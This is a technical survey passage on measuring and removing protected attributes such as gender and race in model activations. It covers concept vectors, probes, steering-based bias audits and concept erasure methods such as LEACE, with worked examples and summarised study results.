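Text is a poor guide to its author's group membership. Sap and colleagues asked their workers whether each author seemed to belong to the group the text targeted. The workers agreed 94% of the time, but mainly because nearly all the answers were "no". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was only 0.17.

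The labelling rule also affects the direction of a CAV. Suppose a layer produces two numbers. The first is 1 if a comment mentions women and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the comment is hostile and 0 if not. All four combinations are equally common. Under Jigsaw's rule, comments with the label "women" average (1, 0.5) and the others average (0, 0.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Under SBIC's rule, only hostile comments about women get the label. The averages are then (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3), and the difference points along (1, 1), which represents hostility as much as women. In Jigsaw's real data, the mix is less even. 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so a vector fitted to them would probably point partly towards toxicity too.

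Language models also respond differently to different signs of the same identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. For users of the same race, names and explicit statements shifted the answers in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.84, while dialect's average correlation with the other cues was 0.49. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that GPT-4 expressed only positive stereotypes when asked about African Americans directly, but only negative ones in response to African American English. A vector fitted to mentions of Black people may therefore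 fail to capture the model's response to dialect.

### CAVs, bottlenecks and bias subspaces on four datasets

Schröder and colleagues tested whether concept vectors can find protected attributes in language models. They used texts from BIOS, Jigsaw, TwitterAAE and CrowS-Pairs, the last of which is a collection of stereotypical sentences labelled with the groups concerned. They fitted a CAV for each group by logistic regression, contrasting that group's texts with all others. They compared the CAVs with bias subspaces, built from a few words or phrases per group, and with concept bottleneck models that had an unconstrained part alongside the identity concepts. They could train the bottleneck models only on BIOS and Jigsaw, which also have task labels. The table gives F1 scores averaged over attributes.

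| Test data | CAV, same dataset | CAV, trained on another | Bottleneck, same dataset | Bottleneck, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| TwitterAAE | – | 0.08 | – | 0.005 |
| Jigsaw | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | – | 0.37 | – | 0.45 |

Gender is easy to detect in BIOS because the label comes from pronouns in the text. Yet CAVs trained on other datasets scored 0.45 on BIOS, while random guessing scores about 0.5 when two groups are equally common. One likely reason is that the datasets use different negative examples. A BIOS vector contrasts women with men, whereas a Jigsaw vector contrasts comments that mention women with all other comments, some of which mention men and most of which mention neither.

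Schröder and colleagues attribute the low scores on TwitterAAE to the change of concept, since they trained the vectors on mentions of race and tested them on dialect. An F1 of 0.08 can result from flagging very few tweets. If half of the tweets have the label and a classifier flags 4% of all tweets at random, its F1 is about 0.07. A detector of racial mentions would behave much like this on tweets that rarely mention race, so the low score does not mean that the vectors pointed the wrong way.

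The researchers also measured how strongly the concept scores correlated with the labels, which doesn't require a cut-off. The correlations were higher for gender and religion than for race and disability. CAVs and bottleneck models did slightly better overall and were best for groups that appeared often in the training data. Bias subspaces did better for marginalised groups than for majority groups, perhaps partly because their word lists give a rare group as much weight as a common one. An auditor concerned about a small minority might therefore prefer a bias subspace, even though it does slightly worse overall. Schröder and colleagues concluded that no method was convincing without further work.

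Even a high score may reveal little about the language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's accuracy with a floor, which is the accuracy a simple classifier reaches from the wording alone. He re-examined probes by Chen and colleagues that read a user's gender from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Two versions of the probe were 94% and 91% accurate, but counts of words and letter sequences gave 92%. On a scale from 0 at the floor to 1 for perfect accuracy, the better probe scores

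(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

so most of its accuracy could have come from word choice.

Language models wrote these conversations while playing users of a given gender. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) argues that such conversations convey identity mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. Garg's results are consistent with this, since a word-count classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations was only 76% accurate on Llama-2-Chat's. A probe trained on such text may detect one model's stereotypes of how women talk.

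### Linear classifiers against small neural networks

In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer give three possible causes of the weak results: the models may represent the attributes poorly, the labels may be inconsistent, or linear methods may be too simple. To test whether linear methods were too simple, they trained a linear classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer on the same activations, taken from a model's last layer and averaged over all tokens. They used eight datasets and a wide range of language models, from BERT to OpenAI's embedding models.

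They measured performance by PR-AUC, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and misses over all cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of texts that have the label. The linear classifiers' overall advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but negligible in size, with a Cohen's *d* (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) of 0.079. The table shows which classifier did significantly better on each dataset and how well the linear one did across the families of language models.

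| Dataset | Better classifier | *d* | PR-AUC of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Neither | – | 0.97–1.00 |
| WinoQueer | Neither | – | 0.99–1.00 |
| StereoSet | Neither | – | 0.54–0.99 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Linear | 0.35 | 0.24–0.80 |
| TwitterAAE | Neural network | 0.55 | 0.50–0.94 |
| Jigsaw | Neural network | 0.47 | 0.16–0.60 |
| SBIC | Linear | 0.10 | 0.08–0.31 |
| ImplicitHate | Neither | – | 0.11–0.23 |

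The exception on TwitterAAE is based on results from few models, because training failed for many others. OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models, the best on most other datasets, did no better than guessing there. Schröder and colleagues suggest that information about dialect may be lost before those models' last layer.

The exception on Jigsaw is better supported. If the neural network's advantage came from memorising one dataset's labels, it should vanish on other datasets. To test this, the researchers chose models for which the neural network had done better, trained both classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the rest. Neural networks trained on Jigsaw beat the linear classifiers by 0.116 on Jigsaw and by 0.04 to 0.07 on SBIC, ImplicitHate and CrowS-Pairs. Those trained on SBIC usually did worse than the linear classifiers. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as SBIC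 or ImplicitHate, so the linear classifiers may have done well elsewhere partly because there was too little data to train anything more complex.

These results support linear classifiers as a first choice when labels are scarce, but they are weaker evidence that models encode protected attributes linearly. On BIOS and WinoQueer, a linear boundary separated the labels almost perfectly. On SBIC and ImplicitHate, both classifiers did poorly, so their similar scores don't show how a model encodes these attributes. The labelling rule may explain some of the poor performance. If 200 posts mention women and 80 of them are offensive, a perfect detector of mentions would flag all 200, but SBIC's rule would count the 120 inoffensive posts (60%) as errors.

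### Combined identities

Most audits examine one attribute at a time. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) contrasts this practice with Kimberlé Crenshaw's theory of intersectionality, which holds that the harm people face because of several identities together is more than the sum of the harms from each. Separate vectors for race and gender can represent only a sum, so they miss any effect specific to the combination.

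Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for White men, (2, 0) for White women, (0, 2) for Black men and (2, 3) for Black women. The step from men to women is (2, 0) for White people and (2, 1) for Black people. If 90% of the men and 90% of the women in the data are White, the difference of means for "female" is (2, 0.1). This nearly matches the step for White people but is at an angle of 24 degrees to the step for Black people. An auditor can measure the interaction from the four averages:

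(2, 3) − (2, 0) − (0, 2) + (0, 0) = (0, 1)

If the result were (0, 0), one gender vector would fit both races.

A model can combine identities additively at one layer without doing so in its output. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five language models conversations with indirect cues to a user's race, gender or age, such as a reference to a holiday or a slang expression. When they combined two kinds of cue, the change in the activations was largely the sum of the separate changes, but the models' film recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate shifts.

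*LLM GerryMandering* also criticises the usual test for intersectional harm, which flags a combination of attributes if it fares worse than each attribute alone. If one attribute lowers a score by 1 and another lowers it by 2, the combination can lower it by 3 and be flagged without any interaction between the two. The paper's own test fits a separate effect for every attribute and looks for differences that those effects don't explain.

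### Who supplies the labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels erase people who are neither men nor women. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) used binary gender because its data sources supported nothing else. Adding gender categories only partly solves this problem. Jigsaw's raters could also choose "transgender" and "other gender", but they marked only 2,499 comments as mentioning transgender people, compared with 53,429 for women. Since learned concepts favour frequent groups, a "transgender" CAV from these data would probably be less reliable than one for women.

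The label can also record the wrong aspect of a protected attribute. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes gender as a combination of self-identity, other people's perceptions and social expectations. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, make a similar distinction for race. The race people name in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race others see them as and the race they think others see them as can all differ. For example, observed race suits studies of discrimination by strangers, while the box on a form suits studies of disease rates.

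Researchers often don't know which of these they have. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, used race as recorded by a Florida sheriff's office. One of the investigation's authors told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had classified people. The annotators' backgrounds matter too. Of the workers who judged which groups SBIC's posts targeted, 82% were White, and all of them lived in the United States or Canada.

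Hanna and colleagues mainly object that a column of labels makes race look like a fixed property of a person, when it is the product of institutions and history. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) likewise argues that rigid groups hide the social relations that create them. A CAV may make race look even more fixed, because a direction that a computer finds inside a network can look like a discovery about race rather than a summary of someone's labels.

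The case for keeping labels is that nobody can measure unequal treatment without them. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the biographies before training, and their classifiers still recognised the occupations of men and women at different rates. They could show this only because they had kept the gender labels. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) accepts that demographic data can help establish claims of unfairness, even though they force complex and often fluid identities into single categories.

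Hanna and colleagues discuss a proposal to replace racial categories with groups that an algorithm infers from residential segregation. They object that people would still interpret the groups as races, and that the official categories affect people's lives in ways an audit has to measure. The same objections apply to clusters that an algorithm finds in a model's activations without labels.

An auditor can keep using the labels and still describe them accurately. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which probes language models that summarise medical records, calls its label "EHR-recorded race", meaning race as entered in an electronic health record. By the same standard, a vector from BIOS represents "she" rather than "he" in a biography, and a vector from Jigsaw represents comments that raters thought referred to women.

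## Testing whether a model's outputs depend on a protected attribute

A vector that separates "she" from "he" in biographies shows that a model encodes the pronoun, but not that the output depends on it. An auditor can test for dependence using TCAV's gradients or steering, which moves the activations along the vector and runs the rest of the model on the changed activations.

### Small steps and large steps

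A gradient describes a model only near the activation where it is computed, so TCAV can disagree with a test that moves the activation a fixed distance along the concept vector. Suppose an applicant's activation has the value *g* = 0 along a gender vector, and the rest of the model turns *g* into the logit max(0, *g* − 1). The slope at 0 is zero, so TCAV detects no sensitivity, but a step of length 2 raises the logit by 1. If the logit is instead min(*g*, 0.01), the slope at 0 is 1, but the same step raises the logit by only 0.01.

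Long steps can produce activations that no real input would produce, so the model's output there may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. A tiny step avoids this problem, but the resulting change in the logit may not change the decision. If a lender approves every applicant with a logit above 0, an applicant with a logit of 3 and a sensitivity of −0.1 would lose the loan only after a step of length 30, assuming the slope stayed constant.

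### Image classifiers and speaking tests

Kim and colleagues used gradients for their early tests of GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that the concept "female" was relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept to the class "ping-pong ball". Stock and Cisse had already reported that ping-pong balls were strongly correlated with one race, and TCAV quantified the association. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes affected "zebra" in earlier layers. These scores don't show whether the networks missed more aprons on men than on women, which would require comparing error rates.

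Labroo and colleagues measured both encoding and sensitivity in their two graders of spoken English, one that uses only a transcript and one that also uses the audio. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier behind each vector (50% is chance) and the average cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the predicted grade (zero means no sensitivity). The figures come from the input to the audio grader's final layers and from the transcript grader's last hidden layer.

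| Concept | Audio: accuracy | Audio: similarity | Transcript: accuracy | Transcript: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 85.0% | −0.02 | 51.8% | −0.11 |
| First language Dutch | 88.5% | 0.04 | 65.6% | 0.48 |
| At least level A2 | 91.8% | 0.17 | 87.4% | 0.54 |

The audio grader encodes much more about the speaker than the transcript grader does, but its grade barely responds to the vectors for gender and Dutch. Some of the classifiers' accuracy may come from memorisation, because this layer produces 2,048 numbers and the classifiers learned from at most 1,657 speakers. The transcript grader's similarity of −0.11 for "female" is also weak evidence of bias, because its last hidden layer has only 20 numbers and two random vectors in 20 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.22.

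The value of 0.48 for Dutch is harder to dismiss, but it could reflect better English rather than bias. Human examiners gave the Dutch speakers an average of 0.82 points more than the others, on a scale from 0 to 6. A vector that contrasts Dutch speakers with everyone else therefore also contrasts better English with worse, and a grader should respond to that difference. Comparing Dutch speakers with others who received the same human grade would help separate the effect of speaking Dutch from that of English proficiency.

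### A census model and two lenders

In *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pendyala and Choi (2022) proposed using TCAV as a measure of fairness. They trained TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, to predict high incomes from the same census data that Wenkmann and Garreau used. Each concept was a condition on a column, such as "gender is female" or "age is under 25". When they made examples by filling each column at random, the concept classifiers became unreliable, because columns such as age and education are related in real people. Rows from a generative model that had learned these relations worked much like real ones.

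The test averages the sensitivities instead of counting how many are positive. Under this test, a model is fair if its average sensitivity to "female" equals its average sensitivity to "male". Because the protected attribute's column has only two values, the two vectors point in roughly opposite directions, so the averages can be equal only if both are close to zero. This can also happen when positive and negative sensitivities cancel out.

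Pendyala and Choi then altered the training data to produce several networks, each with a different gap between the rates at which it predicted high incomes for women and for men. As the gap shrank, so did the difference between the two average sensitivities. They present this as evidence of a link between their measure and demographic parity. One likely reason is that gender is more useful for predicting income when the training data has a larger gap.

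The link need not hold for other models. Suppose two hypothetical lenders have the same applicants, who belong to two groups of equal size. Incomes in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.25 in group 0 and −0.25 in group 1. The activation is (income, *g*), where *g* is the group number, and both lenders approve applicants who score above 0. Lender A's score is the income alone. Lender B's score is the income plus 0.5*g*, so everyone in group 1 gets an extra half point.

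| | Approved: group 0 / group 1 | Parity gap | Sensitivity along (0, 1) | Sensitivity along the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 60% / 40% | 20 points | 0 | −0.45 |
| Lender B | 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Lender A's score has no sensitivity along (0, 1), the direction that changes the group but not income, yet its approval rates for the two groups differ by 20 points. Lender B approves both groups at the same rate, but its score is sensitive to the group for every applicant. Sensitivity compares scores at the same income, while demographic parity compares approval rates given the incomes each group actually has. People may disagree about which lender is unfair, and neither measure can settle that. Someone who thinks the income gap is itself unjust may object to Lender A, and someone who thinks equal incomes deserve equal scores may object to Lender B.

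The last column shows that the choice of vector can reverse the result. Group 1 has lower incomes, so the difference of means is (−0.5, 1), or (−0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length one. It combines a change of group with a loss of income. For a score with fixed weights *w* and group means *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub>,

*w* · (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) = *w* · *m*<sub>1</sub> − *w* · *m*<sub>0</sub>

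so sensitivity along the unscaled difference of means is exactly the gap between the groups' average scores. It therefore behaves much like a parity test. A linear classifier would find (0, 1) here, because *g* separates the groups perfectly.

In the earlier example with stripes, the difference of means was the better choice because the noise was unrelated to the concept. Income is related to the group, so it doesn't average out. An auditor who wants to hold income fixed can select members of the two groups with matching incomes, and the difference of means then becomes (0, 1) as well.

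### Sentiment in a toxicity classifier

A model can also treat groups differently by giving the same evidence different weight. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) call this an issue of process fairness, in contrast to outcome fairness, which covers measures such as equalised odds. They tested how a toxic-comment classifier uses sentiment. Its developer had trained it on the Jigsaw comments and already adjusted the training to reduce errors on harmless comments that mention identities.

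The researchers wrote sentences of the form "They are …" with adjectives from very negative to very positive. Each concept vector was the average activation of 50 such sentences, with no set of counterexamples. They then computed sensitivities on 1,000 random tweets. For the label "toxic", the TCAV score was 0.87 for very negative words, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the rest.

They also checked the gradients against real changes to the text. Adding a very negative sentence to a tweet raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, and a negative one raised it by 0.12. Neutral and positive sentences had almost no effect. These results were consistent with the gradients.

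When Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed very negative and very positive sentences into one concept, adding these sentences raised the probability by 0.11, but the TCAV score was only 0.01. They see this as an advantage of TCAV, because the mixture isn't a coherent concept. But half the sentences raise the probability by 0.22 and the other half lower it by 0.01, which averages about 0.11. A score near zero for a mixed concept therefore doesn't mean that nothing in the mixture affects the model's output.

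Next, they replaced "They" with the names of groups. The table shows some of the TCAV scores for "toxic".

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
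| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even high praise of gay people or Black people pushed the output towards "toxic" for more than 90% of the tweets. The classifier hardly responded to negative remarks about disabled people. "These things are …" scored 0 at every level of sentiment, so the form of the sentence doesn't explain these results. Training for fairer outcomes had evidently not made the classifier treat sentiment the same way for every group.

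A score of 0.93 doesn't mean that the classifier would label a compliment toxic. The test also used only one sentence pattern. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that a model whose sensitivities are as expected isn't necessarily fair, and that their method can't assess fairness towards the people who write the comments.

### Singers' voices in music models

In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) adapted TCAV to four models that turn recordings into embeddings. They used no gradients because these models have no class logits. For each concept, such as "female vocals" or "sung in Portuguese", they fitted 500 vectors, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples within each genre. A genre's score is the share of its recordings that fall on the concept's side of the separating plane.

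In MERT, a model trained on music, the scores for "female vocals" were well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop and above 0.5 for electronic music, R&B and soul. This pattern sometimes differed across the four models. Classical music, for example, had the second-lowest score in MERT but scored above 0.5 in the other three.

Like TCAR, this score measures whether the model encodes the attribute, not whether its outputs depend on it. Even a perfect detector of female voices would give a low score to a genre with few recordings by women. Reviewers of Gebhardt and colleagues' paper raised this concern and accepted the paper only after deciding to give the researchers the benefit of the doubt. The published version describes the test sets as balanced.

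If women sing exactly half of the recordings in each genre, a perfect detector gives every genre a score of 0.5. A genre can score far from 0.5 only if the classifier makes many mistakes. A score of 0.3, for example, means that the classifier put at least 40% of the women's recordings on the male side. The results fit this. For Portuguese, Whisper's classifiers were almost perfect and most genres scored close to 0.5. MuQ-MuLan, which learned from music paired with text, had the least accurate classifiers for female vocals and some of the most extreme scores. In a balanced test, extreme scores suggest that the genre itself shifts recordings along the gender vector.

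One experiment did examine an output. The researchers fitted a hip-hop vector to MuQ-MuLan's embeddings and used it to rank hip-hop recordings, half of them by women. Men dominated the top half of the ranking. The researchers then replaced the hip-hop vector with

(1 − *λ*) × hip-hop vector + *λ* × female vector

and the men's share fell almost in a straight line as *λ* grew. Like Lender B, this method evens out the result by giving one group extra points. It changes the ranking but not the model, as one reviewer pointed out.

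### Language models in four simulated decisions

Most audits of language models are black-box tests, which compare a model's outputs for different inputs, for example after changing "male" to "female" in a loan application. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) compared this approach with steering in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They asked models with seven or eight billion parameters to convict or acquit defendants, rate applicants for credit, admit students to university and answer medical exam questions.

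For steering, they removed any statement of gender or race from the prompt, or replaced it with a neutral one. They then changed each activation *a* to

*a*′ = *a* − *ρu* + *λv*

where *u* is a unit vector for the attribute and *ρ* is the activation's position along it, relative to neutral texts. Subtracting *ρu* puts every input at the same neutral starting point. The vector *v* has the same direction as *u*, with a length chosen so that values of *λ* from −1 to 1 cover the model's usual range between, say, masculine and feminine. The researchers tried 11 values of *λ* and took the slope of the best-fitting line through the outputs as the sensitivity.

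The figures in the table are percentage points. A negative number for gender means fewer predictions of bad credit for women, and a positive number for race means more convictions for Black defendants. In the black-box test of convictions, the defendants' dialect signalled their race.

| Decision | Model | Black-box difference | Steering slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit (gender) | Llama 3.1 | −0.69 | −5.11 |
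| Bad credit (gender) | Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −3.66 |
| Conviction (race) | Ministral | −0.29 | 6.61 |
| Conviction (race) | Saul-7B | 2.91 | 19.66 |

Steering found substantial dependence where the black-box test found little. Both methods gave small values for university admissions and medical questions, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. But the two columns don't measure the effects of equal changes. Each slope gives the effect of a step of 1 in *λ*, which is half the full range, while changing a word in a prompt may move the activation much less. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the outputs depend on these vectors than that the black-box figures are too low by a particular amount.

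To test whether the hidden bias could appear in ordinary use, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the credit applications without stating gender. With names that US records list almost exclusively for one sex, Llama 3.1's difference was −4.26 points, close to the steering result. With all names that belong to one sex at least 90% of the time, it was −1.26. These names are only slightly less informative about gender, yet the difference was much smaller, so the most one-sided names may differ in other ways, such as how common they are. For Fin-Llama3, using names showed bias in the same direction as steering, but stating gender did not.

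The researchers also checked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information, such as credit history. For each variable *x*<sub>i</sub> they computed a Sobol' index,

*S*<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[*y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(*y*)

which is the share of the variation in the output *y* that the variable accounts for on its own. Steering changed the leading indices by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 for adding names. This is reassuring about credit history, but it doesn't show that the vector contains only gender. If the vector also made every applicant look more responsible and lowered every output by five points, the variances and the indices would stay the same. The risk is real, because the researchers built the gender vector from sentences full of gender stereotypes.

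### Does moving along a vector change the attribute?

Steering towards "female" with everything else held fixed resembles an idea that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues formalized in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They call a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a counterfactual world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Critics doubt that such a world is well defined.

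*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) discusses Nora, a Latina woman whose mortgage application an algorithm rejects. Deciding whether she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina requires imagining a Nora who differs only in race. But there are many ways to choose which imagined worlds are most similar to the real one, and the choice can determine whether the same claim is true or false.

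Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to the most competitive departments, and it disappeared when applicants were compared within departments. In the causal model they criticise, sex affects admission directly and through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to mathematics and then changes only the sex on the application form.

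This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that each causal link can change without disturbing the others. It treats sex as a trait that exists independently of social facts, such as the choice of department, and causes them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. They also argue that this social meaning makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, rather than mere irrationality about a physical feature, so an analyst who excludes it leaves out what the test was meant to examine.

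An auditor can answer that steering changes a model's activations, not a person, and that activations can be changed separately whatever sex turns out to be. Llama 3.1 predicts bad credit less often as its activations move towards the feminine end of a particular vector. Knowing this is useful to a bank that wants its model to ignore that vector. Cyberey and colleagues concede that their two-ended vectors grossly oversimplify gender and race, and say they use them only for experiments.

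This answer is sound for claims about the vector, but the objection still applies when the auditor calls the result an effect of gender. An auditor who uses the vector (0, 1) treats income as separate from group membership and clears Lender A, while one who uses the difference of means treats lower pay as part of belonging to group 1 and clears Lender B. The activations don't determine which auditor is right. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that people must agree on what makes up a social group before they can debate what is fair to it, and Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state such choices openly.

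Texts raise the same problem because they can signal race in several ways. In the conviction test, changing the dialect raised Saul-7B's conviction rate for Black defendants by 2.91 points relative to White ones, but stating the defendant's race lowered it by 14.70. Steering gave a slope of 19.66 with a vector built from dialect and 4.62 with one built from texts in which people portrayed a racial identity. The two vectors, however, came from different layers and had different scales. Even if reported accurately, none of these figures measures the effect of race as such.

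## Removing a protected attribute from activations

If a model's outputs depend on a protected attribute, its developer can try to remove the attribute from the model's activations by concept erasure. In this field, "concept" and "protected attribute" usually refer to the same column of labels, *Z*. An eraser fitted to dialect labels therefore removes dialect, even if the researchers call the column "race". The eraser turns the original activation *X* into *X*′, which should carry no information about *Z* but otherwise stay close to *X*. The rest of the model, or a new classifier, then takes *X*′ as input.

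### Linear guardedness

Most of the theory concerns linear predictors. According to *LEACE*, activations linearly guard *Z* if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or the loss used in logistic regression. The paper proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions:

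- The average activation is the same in every group.
- Every entry of *X* has zero covariance with every entry of *Z*.

If all groups have the same average activation, a linear predictor of the protected attribute does no better under a convex loss than if it gave everyone the same output. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the predictor's average loss on a group can't be lower than its loss at the group's average activation.

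The covariance condition follows because, under one-hot coding, the product *X*<sub>i</sub>*Z*<sub>j</sub> equals *X*<sub>i</sub> for members of group *j* and 0 for everyone else, so

Cov(*X*<sub>i</sub>, *Z*<sub>j</sub>) = E[*X*<sub>i</sub>*Z*<sub>j</sub>] − E[*X*<sub>i</sub>] E[*Z*<sub>j</sub>] = Pr(*Z*<sub>j</sub> = 1) × (E[*X*<sub>i</sub> | *Z*<sub>j</sub> = 1] − E[*X*<sub>i</sub>])

Every group has a probability above zero, so the covariance is zero exactly when the group's average equals the overall average. With two groups, a single column of zeros and ones is enough.

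If *Z* is numeric, such as age, it is a single column of measurements, and the guarantee for classifiers no longer holds. Zero covariance then means only that no linear predictor of age has lower squared error than a constant guess. Suppose people aged 20, 40 and 60 are equally common and have activations of 0, 1 and 0 respectively. The covariance with age is zero, so an eraser would change nothing, but a threshold of 0.5 identifies every 40-year-old. A developer who wants to hide age groups from linear classifiers should code age as bands, with one column per band.

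Even when the attribute is categorical, the guarantee covers a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose three people in one group have activations of 1, 1 and −2, and three in another have −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression gives everyone a 50% probability of being in either group. But assigning people above zero to the first group and the rest to the second classifies four of the six correctly. A lender that approved everyone above zero would accept two thirds of the first group and one third of the second. Linear guardedness equalises the groups' average scores, but it doesn't ensure demographic parity in decisions based on those scores.

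### LEACE

The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) achieves linear guardedness with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations, among erasers that apply a linear map and add a constant. Its formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*x* − E[*X*])

where *W* whitens the activations, *P* projects onto the whitened covariance with *Z*, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the whitening.

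The earlier example with stripes and noise shows how this works. Let *c* be 1 for women and −1 for men, in equal numbers, and let *n* be unrelated noise with variance 1. The activation is (*c* + *n*, *n*), so a woman with *n* = 1 is at (2, 1). LEACE changes her activation in three steps:

1. Whiten: rescale the space so that activations vary equally in all directions. Her activation becomes (1.34, 0.45).
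2. Project: remove the part that lies along the whitened covariance with *Z*, which here points along (0.89, −0.45). This leaves (0.45, 0.89).
3. Unwhiten: reverse the rescaling, which gives (1, 1).

Everyone's activation ends up at (*n*, *n*), with the noise intact and *c* gone. Simpler methods do worse on the same data.

| Method | Resulting activation |
|---|---|
| LEACE | (*n*, *n*) |
| Remove the part along the difference of means, (1, 0) | (0, *n*) |
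| Remove the part along the classifier's weights, (1, −1) | (*n* + *c*/2, *n* + *c*/2) |

Removing the component along the difference of means also removes some of the noise. Removing the component along the classifier's weights leaves *c* in both numbers, because the weights measure the attribute but don't give the direction in which it shifts activations. LEACE uses the classifier's direction to measure how much of the attribute an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

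An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a classifier, removes its direction and repeats. In this example, the second round would delete everything that is left. INLP can do a lot of damage in real models too. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, whereas INLP deleted 360 and a classifier still did better than guessing.

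*LEACE* also tested the method on gender in the BIOS biographies, using BERT's last layer. Erasing gender lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it correctly recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A developer who erases gender and then trains a new classifier may therefore improve fairness much less than the first result suggests.

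Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept, but the result depends on the erasure method. In one experiment, researchers removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, fitting each layer's eraser after applying those at earlier layers. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which does not adjust for correlations between activations. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. The model clearly uses part-of-speech information, but SAL probably caused some of the extra error by removing other information too.

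### Removing information that linear classifiers miss

A nonlinear classifier can still recover *Z* from linearly guarded activations. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when *Z* = 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when *Z* = 0, the same arrangement as the striped and unstriped animals earlier. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every point unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 when *Z* = 1 and −1 when *Z* = 0, and a small neural network can learn that rule.

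*LEACE* conjectures that no eraser can block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the eraser's designer knows how the data were generated. Several later methods are nevertheless designed to block non-linear classifiers.

**LEOPARD.** The method that Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose looks for a projection after which the groups have the same distribution, not just the same average. It measures the difference between two groups with a kernel *κ*, which is large for nearby points:

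MMD² = average *κ* within group 0 + average *κ* within group 1 − 2 × average *κ* between the groups

With *κ* = exp(−distance²/2), the four points give a difference of about 0.75. Projecting them onto the first coordinate puts both groups at 1 and −1, which reduces the difference to zero and makes *Z* unrecoverable, but also discards the second coordinate. LEOPARD's user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the attribute along with more of the other information. LEOPARD handles only categorical attributes. Because its matching is approximate, Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that first applies a form of LEACE to make the groups' averages equal.

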